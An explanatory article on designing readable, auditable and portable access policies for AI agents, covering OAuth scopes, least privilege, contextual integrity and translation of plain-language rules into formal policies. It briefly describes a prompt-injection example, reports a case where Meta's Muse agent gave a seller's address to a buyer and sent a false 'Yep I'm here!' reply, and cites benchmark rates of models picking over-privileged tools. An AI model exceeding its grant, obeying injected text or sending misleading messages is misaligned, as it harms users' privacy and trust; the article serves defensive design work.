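# Access policies for AI agents that people can read and services can share

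## What an access policy is and why AI agents make it harder

An access policy is a set of rules that specify which resources a person or program may use, what they may do with them, and under what conditions. Employers use these rules to keep staff out of each other's files, and phones use them to keep a game from reading the contact list. AI agents are a newer kind of program that needs such rules. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task by calling software tools that do things such as search a mailbox, open a document, or fill in a form. To do this for a person, the agent needs access to that person's accounts, and someone has to decide how much access to allow.

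A traveller asks an AI assistant to prepare the expense report for a work trip to Lisbon. The assistant needs perhaps a dozen emails, such as the flight booking, the hotel invoice and a few taxi receipts. Her mailbox holds thousands of others, including medical results and a letter about her salary. She can easily tell the assistant to read only what the report requires, but the permission that mail services usually offer covers the whole mailbox.

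In computer security, the emails are *resources*, and reading, sending and deleting them are *operations*. A *principal* is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and trace. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "the unit of accountability". The traveller, the assistant and the traveller's employer are all principals, and the employer may have its own rules about where company mail can go.

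When she hands over the task, she passes on part of her authority, called the *grant*, under certain conditions. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the grant from an *approval*, which is a person's explicit yes to one sensitive step or to a wider grant. They also distinguish it from the availability of a tool, since an assistant may have a working "send" function without the authority to send anything.

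The assistant proves its grant with a *credential*, data that it attaches to its requests. The *enforcement point* is the component that checks each request against the policy and allows or blocks it. The mail service is the obvious place for it here. The check protects the mailbox only if no request can bypass it, a property security engineers call complete mediation.

The standard rule for how much access to grant is *least privilege*. In Jerome Saltzer's 1974 wording, which Seamons reproduces in lecture slides, every program should work with the least privilege "necessary to complete the job". For the expense report, that means read-only access to a dozen emails until the report is filed.

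### What a person approves when she clicks "Allow"

Most large web services use OAuth, a protocol that lets a person give an app access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard for the protocol's second version, describes how people previously gave their passwords to third-party apps, which stored them, typically in clear text. Each app could reach far more than it needed, and people could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too.

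Under OAuth the app gets a credential of its own. For the assistant and the mailbox, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant sends the traveller's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, along with its own identifier and the *scope* it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read mail".
2. The traveller logs in on the provider's page, so the assistant never handles her password. She sees the request and approves or refuses it.
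3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works once, and the standard recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an *access token*, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. It may also receive a refresh token, with which it can get new access tokens later while she is away.
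5. The assistant attaches the access token to its requests for mail. The mail server validates the token and, if it is good, delivers the messages.

The server enforces access in the last step, where it has little besides the scope to base its decision on, so control depends heavily on which scopes exist. The standard leaves each provider's authorization server to define them. Google lists fourteen for Gmail. An assistant that reads receipts would naturally use `gmail.readonly`, described as "View your email messages and settings". A narrower scope gives access to labels and headers but not message bodies, so the assistant could see that the hotel had written but not what the room cost. Another gives access to messages only while an add-on is running, which limits when the program can read messages but not which ones. No scope in the list selects messages by sender, date, topic or purpose.

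Her click therefore leaves much of what the assistant does unrestricted. The token does not limit which messages the assistant may read, so the mail server will accept a request for the medical results as readily as one for the taxi receipt. The token does not record the purpose either, so the server cannot distinguish reading an email to total up expenses from reading it to build an advertising profile. Nor does it control what happens to the text once the assistant has it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already named this last problem *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares access control to a gate that determines whether the agent gets in. Controlling where the data goes afterwards requires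 a separate technique, information-flow control.

An app's access can also last indefinitely. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end access only after the app has left it unused for six months, and that a few never end it.

Li and colleagues also installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and compared the data each app requested with the data its advertised function required. Fifty (81 percent) requested more than they needed. The figure depends on judgement, because the source code was closed and two of the researchers inferred the apps' needs from their descriptions, but the individual cases are hard to dispute. WellyBox, which is similar to the expense assistant, needs the receipts attached to emails. Developers often can't collect less data even when they want to. AwardWallet, for example, extracts itineraries from flight confirmations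 but has to request every message because Gmail's interface offers nothing narrower that would work.

The timing results support the same conclusion. Seven of the apps needed data once, at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. Fewer than 3 percent needed standing access at the developer's discretion, which is what a typical OAuth grant effectively gives.

One remedy is to define finer scopes, which the protocol allows. Google has done this for calendars, with a scope that shows only whether a person is free or busy. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, doubt that this can go far enough. They point out that a scope names an operator, such as "transfer money", while a task calls for an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Covering every combination of amount and recipient would take an endless number of scopes. Some values also do not exist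 yet when the person gives consent. If the task is to move a quarter of one bank balance to another bank, no scope written in advance can contain the amount. In the paper's simulations, every call that kept the right operator but changed the amount or recipient passed a check based on operators alone.

The expense report has the same structure, because nobody knows which hotel's emails matter until the assistant has found the booking. It is harder than the bank transfer in one respect, since the correct transfer amount can be computed, while whether a dinner with a client belongs to the trip is a matter of opinion. Some extensions of OAuth let a request carry more detail than a scope name, but someone still has to supply the right detail.

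### Limiting the task or limiting the data

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) names two ways a person can limit an assistant. *Task scoping* specifies the work, such as preparing the expense report for the Lisbon trip. *Resource scoping* specifies the data and tools, such as read-only access to twelve messages and use of the expense form. Each restricts the other to some extent. A well-designed agent with a narrow task has no reason to open unrelated files, and an agent without access to the payroll system cannot do payroll.

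South and colleagues want resource scoping to be the foundation. Resources are mostly discrete things that a system can list and group, so ordinary code can check a request against the list and give the same answer every time. The check also holds when the language model goes wrong. Suppose one of the emails contains hidden text telling the assistant to collect the traveller's medical records, an attack known as prompt injection. An assistant limited only by a sentence in its instructions may obey, but if it has access to only the twelve messages, it can't reach the records even if it tries.

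They acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. Rules about resources fit open-ended tasks badly, grow long when there are many resources, and have to be rewritten for each new system. Sharma and colleagues also object that an agent can stay within its limits and still do the wrong thing. A $500 spending limit, for example, does not entitle an agent told to pay $100 to pay $499. Similarly, a correct list of twelve emails keeps the assistant out of the rest of the mailbox but does not ensure that it does the right thing with those twelve.

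The traveller's more immediate problem is producing the list, because she thinks about tasks while the mail service checks access to resources. This difference between how a person states a limit and how a system can check it is called the *semantic gap*, and someone or something has to translate between the two for every new task. She could pick out the twelve messages by hand, but she would then be doing much of the assistant's work.

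### Why a phone app's permissions can be settled in advance

Phones seem to have solved a similar problem. An Android developer picks the permissions an app needs from a fixed menu, and the user grants or refuses them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes a similar model for agents. Each skill (a package of instructions and code that an agent can load) declares the permissions it needs, the user approves them, and the software running the agent checks them every time the agent uses a tool. Current products fall short of this model. IronClaw, for example, has four coarse permissions for its tools, and the paper found that finer control is uncommon in practice.

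The phone model depends on the developer knowing beforehand what an app will need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is possible because an app generally has one purpose and performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent's developer cannot know this, because the user states a goal in ordinary language, often incompletely, and the agent decides on the steps. The same assistant may do expenses on Monday and plan a birthday party on Tuesday.

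Its needs also change during a task. The assistant starts with the flight confirmation and learns from it that a colleague booked the hotel, so the invoice is in a thread with that colleague. One taxi receipt is missing, and the charge appears only on a card statement in another service. If she had fixed the grant at the start, it would have been either too narrow for this or so wide that it covered the whole mailbox again. Zhou and Zhang count having an incomplete plan at the time of delegation among the field's basic difficulties.

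Another difficulty they raise comes from the text an agent reads. The assistant can legitimately use a booking email to learn which hotel to look for. An email asking it to forward all receipts to a new address also contains information, but the sender has no authority over the traveller's mail. The agent must let text influence its choices but not expand its permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly says that an agent should infer helpful steps but should not "invent new authority". This is hard, according to the survey, because useful tasks require the agent to interpret ambiguous requests.

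The agent also chooses how to do the task, which affects the permissions it needs. The assistant could read the receipts on the traveller's own computer, or upload them to an outside service that extracts the totals. Either method produces the report, but uploading discloses her receipts to another company. Zhou and Zhang argue that every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but unnecessary for the task, so limiting the plan to the permissions it needs would not prevent the disclosure.

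Some evidence suggests that models lean towards tools with more privilege than they need. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege, had models choose among tools with different levels of access. In its email tasks, GPT-5.4-mini chose an overly broad tool 57 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 46 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 42 percent. For five of six models, at least 95 percent of the failures were choices of overly broad tools. The benchmark's broad tools need fewer parameters and are described as convenient, which makes them tempting to choose, so the rates may not carry over to other toolsets. But real broad tools are tempting for similar reasons, since calling "clean up mailbox" is less work than making a precise search.

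Finally, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that OAuth assumes software acts for one person with a subset of that person's permissions, while companies increasingly use agents that work for teams. It gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because the chief can, so it may reveal them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them.

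### Readable, auditable, portable

If a scope is too coarse and a plain sentence too loose, what would a good policy look like? Three demands serve as tests.

A policy is *readable* if a person can predict from it what the agent may do. The traveller should be able to tell from the rule whether it covers the email from her doctor. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents a policy format for AI applications, opens with this requirement because lawyers and compliance officers, as well as programmers, have to work with the rules.

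A policy is *auditable* if a person can check afterwards what it allowed and what the agent did. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say that the human at the start of the delegation chain should be able to trace each consequential action back to a person, see that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably make all of this possible from end to end.

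A policy is *portable* if another service that applies it reaches the same decisions. This matters when the expense assistant passes receipts to an accounting service, or the traveller changes mail providers. Zhou and Zhang describe how easily a policy's meaning can be lost. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to Bob. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists open standards for AI permissions among the work still to do and describes permission frameworks made for AI as being at a relatively early stage.

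A coarse scope is fairly readable. Anyone can predict from "View your email messages and settings" that the assistant may read everything. The tests become difficult, and start to conflict, only when the policy must also respect least privilege. "The emails needed for the Lisbon expense report" is easy to read, but two services could disagree about whether to include emails about the client dinner, and an auditor would have to make the same judgement again. A list of twelve message identifiers requires no judgement, and an auditor can compare it with the log line by line, but it is meaningless to the traveller and to any mail service other than the one that assigned the identifiers. Rules about senders and dates fall somewhere in between.

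*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. None combined low effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and *deterministic enforcement*, meaning checks by fixed code without a language model's judgement. Twelve kept the user's effort low, and of those, five also had deterministic enforcement and two others had formal rules. These criteria are not quite the three tests above, but formal rules and fixed checks are much of what makes a policy auditable and portable.

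The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 tended towards one extreme or the other. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not give it in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. The combination may still be possible. The proposals in the survey all date from 2024 or later, and Michael and Roesner judged that a few come close.

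## Stating which emails the agent may read

The traveller can say in one sentence that the assistant may read only the emails needed for the Lisbon expense report. Her mail service cannot check whether an email meets that rule, so she must either replace it with a rule the service can check or let another program decide which emails qualify. Suppose her mailbox holds 8,000 messages and the report needs 12 of them.

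She could let the assistant read the whole mailbox, only messages that arrived around the dates of the trip, or only messages from listed senders such as the airline, the hotel chain and the taxi firms. She could also have a language model read every message and release the ones it judges relevant. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Messages the assistant receives | Needed messages among them | Share of received messages that were needed | Share of the 12 needed messages caught |
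|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mailbox | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% | 100% |
| Date range | 250 | 9 | 3.6% | 75% |
| Sender list | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Relevance model | 14 | 11 | 78.6% | 91.7% |

The last two columns show what search engineers call precision and recall. The date range has a precision of 9/250, because it lets the agent read 250 messages and only nine of them matter. Its recall is 9/12, because it excludes three of the 12 messages that matter.

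The date range misses the flight confirmation, which arrived two months before the trip, and the corrected hotel invoice, which arrived three weeks after it. It also includes every other email that arrived the week of the trip, including a message from her doctor. The sender list misses the invoice that a colleague forwarded and a receipt that a taxi driver sent from a personal address. She could add the colleague to the list, but then the assistant could read everything else the colleague has sent her.

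Combining the two rules helps less than one might hope. If a message must satisfy both, fewer than 60 get through, but only seven to nine of the needed ones are among them. If either is enough, the assistant gets ten to twelve of the needed messages and somewhere between 251 and 303 in total. (The exact figures depend on how far the two sets overlap.)

Too much access is harder to repair than too little. If the rule misses a taxi receipt, the traveller can forward it, but she can't retract a message that the assistant's maker has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, says in Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. Still, a rule that keeps missing receipts is a nuisance, and widening it is the quickest fix.

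The relevance model's privacy exposure depends on who runs it. It looks like the best option in the table because it gives the assistant only 14 messages, three of them unneeded, and misses just one needed message. But a program has to read all 8,000 messages to choose those 14. If the mail provider runs that program on the servers where the mail already sits, no new company sees the mailbox. If the assistant's maker runs it, the maker receives the whole mailbox, and the exposure is the same as in the table's top row.

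The traveller also can't tell from the rule which 14 messages the model will select. She has to run the model to find out, and a later version may choose differently, whereas she can check any email against a date range by looking at its date. One compromise is to let the model read only the messages that match the dates or the senders. It would then read at most 303 messages, but it couldn't find a receipt that both rules had missed.

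The table also treats every message alike, which is its main weakness as a measure of privacy. Three wrongly released messages might do her a lot of harm if one of them is about her health, while fifty airline newsletters would do none.

### What the mail service can check

A mail service stores the sender, the recipients, the date and any labels for each message. It can also search the text for a word, but "Lisbon" appears in plenty of newsletters and may not appear in a taxi receipt. It has no field for "needed for the expense report", and one would be hard to add because whether an email is needed depends on the report, the trip and the employer's rules. If the company switches to a fixed daily allowance for meals, the dinner receipts no longer belong in the twelve, although the mailbox hasn't changed.

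This is a clear example of the semantic gap. To close it for one trip, the traveller would have to sort the messages herself, for instance under a "Lisbon expenses" label that the service can check.

Words that seem to describe the message itself have the same problem. South and colleagues give "sensitive data" and "private emails" as examples of terms whose meaning depends on context, and they worry most about conflicting instructions. The traveller might reasonably tell the assistant to read whatever the expense report requires and also to stay out of her private emails. A receipt for medicine bought in Lisbon may fall under both instructions, and neither specifies which takes priority.

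What the agent does with an email matters as well as which email it is. For example, according to *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025), whether an agent should delete an email can depend on what the email contains, whether the user wants to clear out trash or erase sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

A system can therefore enforce a rule perfectly and still do what the user did not want. If the traveller settles for the date range, the mail service will apply it correctly, and the assistant will read the message from her doctor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcement outside the model, but it concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy matches what the user intended. It lists verifying that match as an open research problem.

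In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle his listings. Muse accepted a low offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account falsely told him "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he gave up and left.

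The Guardian's headline for the story included the words "without permission". David Singleton, who works on Muse, replied that in similar cases Meta had investigated, Muse had been following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

A few weeks later, KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, explained what had happened. When Robb first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, he had chosen "always allow". He had also put his pickup address in a template for replies to prospective buyers. The software treated his choice as permission to share the address and accept offers, but Robb had assumed that the agent would still check with him before doing either.

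Muse also made a different kind of mistake when it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, an error Meta acknowledged. A simple check in ordinary code would have helped, since a minimum price is a number that code can compare with an offer. Better wording would not have fixed this problem.

### Describing a flow instead of a secret

Robb objected to the agent giving his address to that buyer before he had agreed to anything. He was not trying to keep the address secret, since anyone who sells a keyboard for pickup has to tell the buyer where to come. The most widely used theory for objections of this sort is *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) summarises privacy under this theory as information flowing appropriately, which does not require the information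 to be secret.

Information that people share in one setting comes with expectations about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. Breaching those expectations violates privacy. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer respect them, stresses that transmitting sensitive text is not in itself a violation. A clinic can properly send a diagnosis to a specialist, but it violates the patient's privacy if it sends the same page to her employer.

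Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum gave the theory a formal framework in 2006. Research on agents commonly describes a flow with five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with her consent"

*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives these five values for an example in which an insurance agent tells her AI assistant to send a client's insurance information to a coworker. She is the sender, the coworker is the recipient, the client is the subject, the type is insurance information, and the terms are a reply by direct message on Slack. Even with all five values known, it is unclear whether the assistant should send the message, because that depends on facts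 missing from the instruction, such as what the coworker is assigned to do.

Suppose one of the receipts from the traveller's week in Lisbon is from a pharmacy and names a prescription medicine. The agent may read it under the date-range rule because it falls within the allowed dates. A model looking for travel expenses could easily release it too, since she bought the medicine on the trip. The receipt is part of at least three flows.

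| | The pharmacy emails the receipt | The assistant reads it | The assistant attaches it to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Pharmacy | Mail service | Assistant, for the traveller |
| Recipient | Traveller | Assistant and the company that runs it | Employer's finance office |
| Subject | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Type of information | Medicine, price, date | Medicine, price, date | Medicine, price, date |
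| Terms | Record of a purchase | To find the trip's expenses | To claim the money back |

Nobody would object to the pharmacy's email, but most people would object to the attachment because a finance clerk would learn what medicine the traveller takes. The text of the receipt is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish them.

Small changes to the parameters can change the verdict. If the company pays for medicine abroad and the traveller has decided to claim it, the attachment is fine. If the assistant blacks out the name of the medicine and leaves the price, the type of information is different, and the finance office may still have all it needs. If she was collecting the medicine for a sick colleague, the subject is the colleague, and the traveller's consent is no longer enough.

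The middle column is difficult because the assistant may have to open the receipt to find out that it should leave it alone. A rule about which emails the assistant may read covers only this column and can't cover the next one, whichever emails it lists. The traveller needs one rule that lets the assistant read receipts from the trip, and another that requires it to ask her before it sends the employer anything about her health. Even then, the mail service has no field for "about her health".

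Robb's case can be described in the same way. The address was the right type of information for a buyer to have, and a buyer was the right kind of recipient. But Robb's terms were that he agree to the sale first, and "Always allow" gave him no way to state them.

Contextual integrity is more useful for deciding what questions to ask than for answering them. People have long had expectations about doctors and employers, but they have had very little time to form any about an assistant that reads pharmacy receipts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says more generally that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because one instruction can lead an agent through several services and contexts at once. Researchers disagree about whether the theory needs replacing or only a new way of applying it.

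South and colleagues propose a practical version, in which a person gives the agent separate credentials for different areas, such as work and personal life. A service could then refuse an agent that tries to use the information for a personal task under the work credential, or the reverse. This would suit someone with separate work and personal mailboxes, but the traveller has only one, which holds both her medical results and her hotel invoice.

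Google published a technical report on these questions in 2026, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, with Nissenbaum among its many authors. Michael and Roesner cite it and the 2006 framework for the claim that the right permissions depend on the user as well as the context. Their own example is a product that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a customer who books through a small specialist travel service, and too loose for one who never wants an agent to send passport details to anyone. Writing the rule more carefully would not solve either problem, because the two customers want different rules.

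### Five ways to write the rule

Users who want different rules need a way to state them. Michael and Roesner surveyed the methods researchers have proposed. They began with prominent papers on agent security and followed the citations, from April to early June 2026, until they had 30 works. They dropped nine that dealt with language models on their own, set one policy for all users of a product, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, twelve preprints and one open-source program without a paper.

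The survey is useful but rough. Two of the preprints are versions of the same project, and the first author did most of the sorting alone. The table shows how many systems offer each form of rule to the user and how many use it internally. The middle column adds up to 22 because one system, AC4A, offers its users two forms.

| Form of the rule | Systems that offer it to the user | Systems that use it internally |
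|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | 5 | 4 |
| Security labels | 3 | 4 |
| Structured rules | 2 | 10 |
| Natural language | 6 | 1 |
| Arbitrary code | 1 | 1 |
| None | 5 | 1 |

The columns differ most for structured rules and natural language. Ten systems use structured rules internally, but the user writes them in only two. In the other eight, a language model produces the rules, either by translating the user's sentence (three systems) or by predicting them from the task and its context (five), and the user may never see them.

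The expense rule can be written in all five forms, and each tells the traveller something different.

**Fixed choices** are familiar from phones. The rule would be "Read email: once", chosen from a menu of "always", "once" and "never". The traveller can predict that the assistant will get in and should have to ask again next time, but not which messages it will read, because the menu doesn't mention messages. Even "once" is ambiguous, since it could mean one email, one search or one expense report. Robb's "always allow" was a choice of this kind, and he misjudged what it included.

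**Security labels** come from information-flow control, which tracks where data goes after a program has read it. The simplest version has two labels, private and public, and private data may not flow to a public destination. The traveller's rule would mark her mailbox as private and the expense form, which her employer reads, as public. She can then predict that nothing marked private will end up in the form. This also keeps out the taxi receipts, so someone has to mark the twelve needed messages as public before the assistant can do its job.

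Labels are the only one of the five forms built around the right-hand column of the pharmacy table. A lay reader who knows how each message is labelled can predict a lot. But Michael and Roesner found that these systems often let users label only their own request, not the outside data or the tools, so the traveller would depend on labels she did not choose.

**Structured rules** let the user combine conditions from a set that the system defines. Hers might look like this:

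```
allow reading a message
  if   the sender is the airline, the hotel chain or a listed taxi firm
  and  the date is between 1 March and 15 May
otherwise ask me
```

This form lets her predict the most about any particular message. For example, her doctor is not on the list, so she knows the assistant has to ask. But she can't predict how the rule will behave across the whole mailbox, because she can't tell from it how many messages match or whether all twelve are among them. She also may not know that the hotel's invoices come from a billing company's address. A service could help by showing her the matching messages before she agrees to the rule.

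The last line also matters because it sets what happens when an action breaks a rule. Progent, one of the two systems that let users write such rules, offers a choice of three responses. With a narrow list, the assistant will sometimes interrupt the traveller if she has chosen to be asked, and it will miss some receipts if she has chosen a flat refusal.

**Natural language** is the sentence she started with: "Read only the emails needed for the Lisbon expense report." She understands it well enough to apply it herself. She can predict what the software will do with easy cases, such as the hotel invoice and the letter about her salary, but not with the client dinner or the pharmacy receipt, because that depends on how a model interprets the sentence. This is the only one of the five rules that states her purpose, which would help anyone who later has to decide a doubtful case.

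**Arbitrary code** means that the user can write any program as the rule. AgentSpec is the only system in the survey that allows this. A programmer might write:

```
def may_read(message):
    trip = find_booking("Lisbon")
    return (message.has_attachment
            and trip.booked_on <= message.date <= trip.end + days(30)
            and message.sender not in my_doctors)
```

The program looks up the trip and works out the dates, so it can use facts that nobody knew when the traveller consented. It would include the early flight confirmation, as long as that email has an attachment. But most lay readers could predict very little of what the program would do from reading it. They might guess that attachments matter and that doctors are excluded. They would probably not notice that the result depends on `find_booking`, which the rule names but does not define. That function might run a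 simple text search or send the whole mailbox to a language model.

Five of the 21 systems give the user no form and instead predict the rule from the request or other context. The traveller types her task and has no permissions to read in advance unless the system shows her its prediction.

None of the 21 systems fully combines low user effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but Michael and Roesner identify two that come close. AC4A lets users write in plain language or pick from a menu but lacks a worked-out formal basis. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and fixed checks, but the user must make decisions on every query.

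FORGE, which uses a language model to turn plain-language rules into a formal notation, complicates this conclusion slightly. It appears in the paper's own lists for all three aims, and Michael and Roesner don't explain where it falls short. They think a system that meets all three is within reach, because designers have already met the aims two at a time. Seven systems, for example, appear in the paper's lists for both deterministic enforcement and formal rules.

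The mailbox example gives some reason to be less confident. Formal rules and fixed checks go together easily because both need terms with definite values, such as a sender or a date. Keeping the traveller's effort low conflicts with this, because the easiest thing for her to write is a sentence about her purpose. A designer can nominally satisfy all three aims by having a model turn her sentence into a formal rule, but whether the assistant reads the right twelve emails then depends on how well the model translates it.

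The survey also found a gap that matters for the relevance model and its 8,000 messages. Nearly all the systems are designed on the assumption that the company running the agent is trustworthy and that the danger is a confused or manipulated agent. Only one of the 21, GAAP, accounts for a user who wants to keep private data from the agent's provider. By the other systems' standards, a filter that sends the whole mailbox to the provider and passes 14 messages to the assistant would count as a success.

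## Translating plain-language rules into enforceable ones

It is easiest for the traveller to write her rule as a sentence, but her mail service can check it most easily as a list of conditions on senders and dates. Several research groups use a language model to translate such sentences into conditions, as does Amazon in a commercial product.

South and colleagues give a small example with files instead of emails. A user wants an agent to work in the directories about "projectAlpha" but to stay out of the financial folders. With the automatic checks that later systems have added, the procedure runs like this:

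1. The user writes the limit in ordinary language.
2. A language model drafts a rule in a *policy language*, a formal notation for access rules that software can evaluate. Here it lists the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to "financials2023".
3. Software checks the draft for errors.
4. The user reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and approves it.
5. Fixed code applies the approved rule to every request.

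The meaning of a policy can change a lot in step 2. The user excluded financial folders in general, while the rule excludes one folder by name. If a colleague later adds "financials2024" to a projectAlpha directory, the user's sentence still excludes that folder, but the rule may let the agent in.

South and colleagues reject plain-language instructions to the agent as the only safeguard, because people give poor instructions, prompt injection can override good ones, and an auditor has little to inspect afterwards. They grant that anyone can write such instructions and that these can cover nuances that formal rules handle badly. Relying on instructions alone would also be simpler than translating them into formal rules. But a formal rule works the same way whether the request comes from an agent or an ordinary script, and an organisation can keep a record of its versions. *If Agents Were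 Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that a model enforcing its own instructions also reads the untrusted data, so an attack that gets through can disable the safeguard as well.

Translation still relies on a model's judgement about what "needed for the Lisbon expense report" means. But the model can make that judgement before the assistant opens any email, and the traveller can check the resulting rule before it takes effect.

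### What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a demanding standard, which it calls mutual entailment. The sentence and the formal rule must agree on every decision in every state that the system can reach. A state includes anything a decision might depend on, such as the contents of the mailbox, the date, and whether the assistant has filed the report yet. Write N(r, s) for the decision that the traveller's sentence implies for request r in state s, and P(r, s) for the decision that the rule gives. The translation is correct if

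N(r, s) = P(r, s) for every request r and every reachable state s.

The translation can fail in two ways. If the enforceable policy P allows a request that the plain-language policy N forbids, the assistant gets access that the traveller did not mean to give. If P forbids a request that N allows, the assistant cannot finish the report.

Software can work out P for any request, and for some policy languages it can compare two formal rules over all possible requests. N is the obstacle, because the traveller's sentence is unclear about the client dinner and someone has to interpret it. If a language model interprets it, the interpretation is only probably right, and so is any automatic check that relies on it.

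The paper therefore relaxes the standard into three research problems: grounding, checkability and synthesis.

*Grounding* means deciding what the words refer to. Before anyone can compare the traveller's sentence with a rule, they have to settle which bookings belong to "the Lisbon trip" and which facts about a message the rule can use. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A musician shares an album through an app and lets band members download the tracks. If the translator gives each user a role and checks for "band member", a member of any band could download her album. The rule should look up the band that made the album and check whether the user belongs to it. Both versions are valid code, and no later check can detect the mistake because they all use the vocabulary chosen at this stage.

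*Checkability* is the problem of making the comparison reliable by restricting what people and translators can write. If the traveller has to use the form "read messages from these senders between these dates", it is easy to judge whether a rule matches, but she has then done most of the translation herself.

*Synthesis* is the problem of building a translator that comes with a limit on how far its rules can differ from the original sentence, and that can update those rules as the task changes. The translators described below come with success rates on test sentences but no such limit. There has been more progress on updates. For example, AutoCedar records which sentence each part of a rule came from, so when someone corrects a sentence, it redoes only the parts that depend on that sentence and keeps the approvals for the rest.

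### Two translators and their errors

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates sentences into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. A model identifies which sentences state access rules, resolves pronouns and splits compound sentences. It then extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. Software compares these parts with a list of the organisation's valid terms, and the model writes Rego code that denies whatever it does not explicitly allow. Other programs check the code's style, compile it and test it.

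The purpose field would suit the traveller's sentence, which is mostly about purpose. But it only helps if the policy engine has a trustworthy source for the purpose of each request.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran the tool on 485 access-control sentences from an existing research dataset. The tool filtered out 96 as ambiguous, and 18 of the other 389 produced code that did not compile. For the remaining 371 rules, the tool generated requests that each rule should allow and requests that it should refuse. Of these rules, 305 (82.2 percent) passed on the requests they should allow, and 367 (98.9 percent) passed on the requests they should refuse.

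The 98.9 percent offers limited reassurance, because a rule that refuses everything would pass every test of refusal. The tests also come from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model omits the words "during business hours", they will be missing from both the rule and its tests, and the rule will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to separate test generation from code generation. They attribute most of the failures on requests that should be allowed to badly generated tests. This is plausible, since the pass rate fell to 62.1 percent when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model.

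*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) presents a method for translating plain-language rules into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US government standard that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and the permissions that connect them. The language model only fills in a template for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar restricts the model's output as it generates text, so it cannot, for instance, put a resource where a user belongs. A compiler with fixed rules then builds the graph and links every permission to its source sentence.

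The system checks the result by *back-translation*. Software turns each rule back into plain English, and a language model, in a separate call, checks whether the source sentence states that rule. A few fixed checks look for omissions that would leave the model with nothing to examine. A person then reviews whatever the checks flag.

Habib and colleagues tested this on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. Every output compiled with the grammar and 32 failed to compile without it, but the grammar hardly changed the accuracy. With some help from a language model, the researchers checked each output against its source sentence without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7 percent of the outputs faithful, leaving 31 errors. Their earlier system, which used several commercial models,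 scored 90.2 percent.

| Type of error | Number | Caught by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or duty recorded only as one thing belonging to another | 18 | 17 |
| Wrong trigger for a duty | 7 | 7 |
| Condition dropped | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| Empty source sentence | 1 | 1 |

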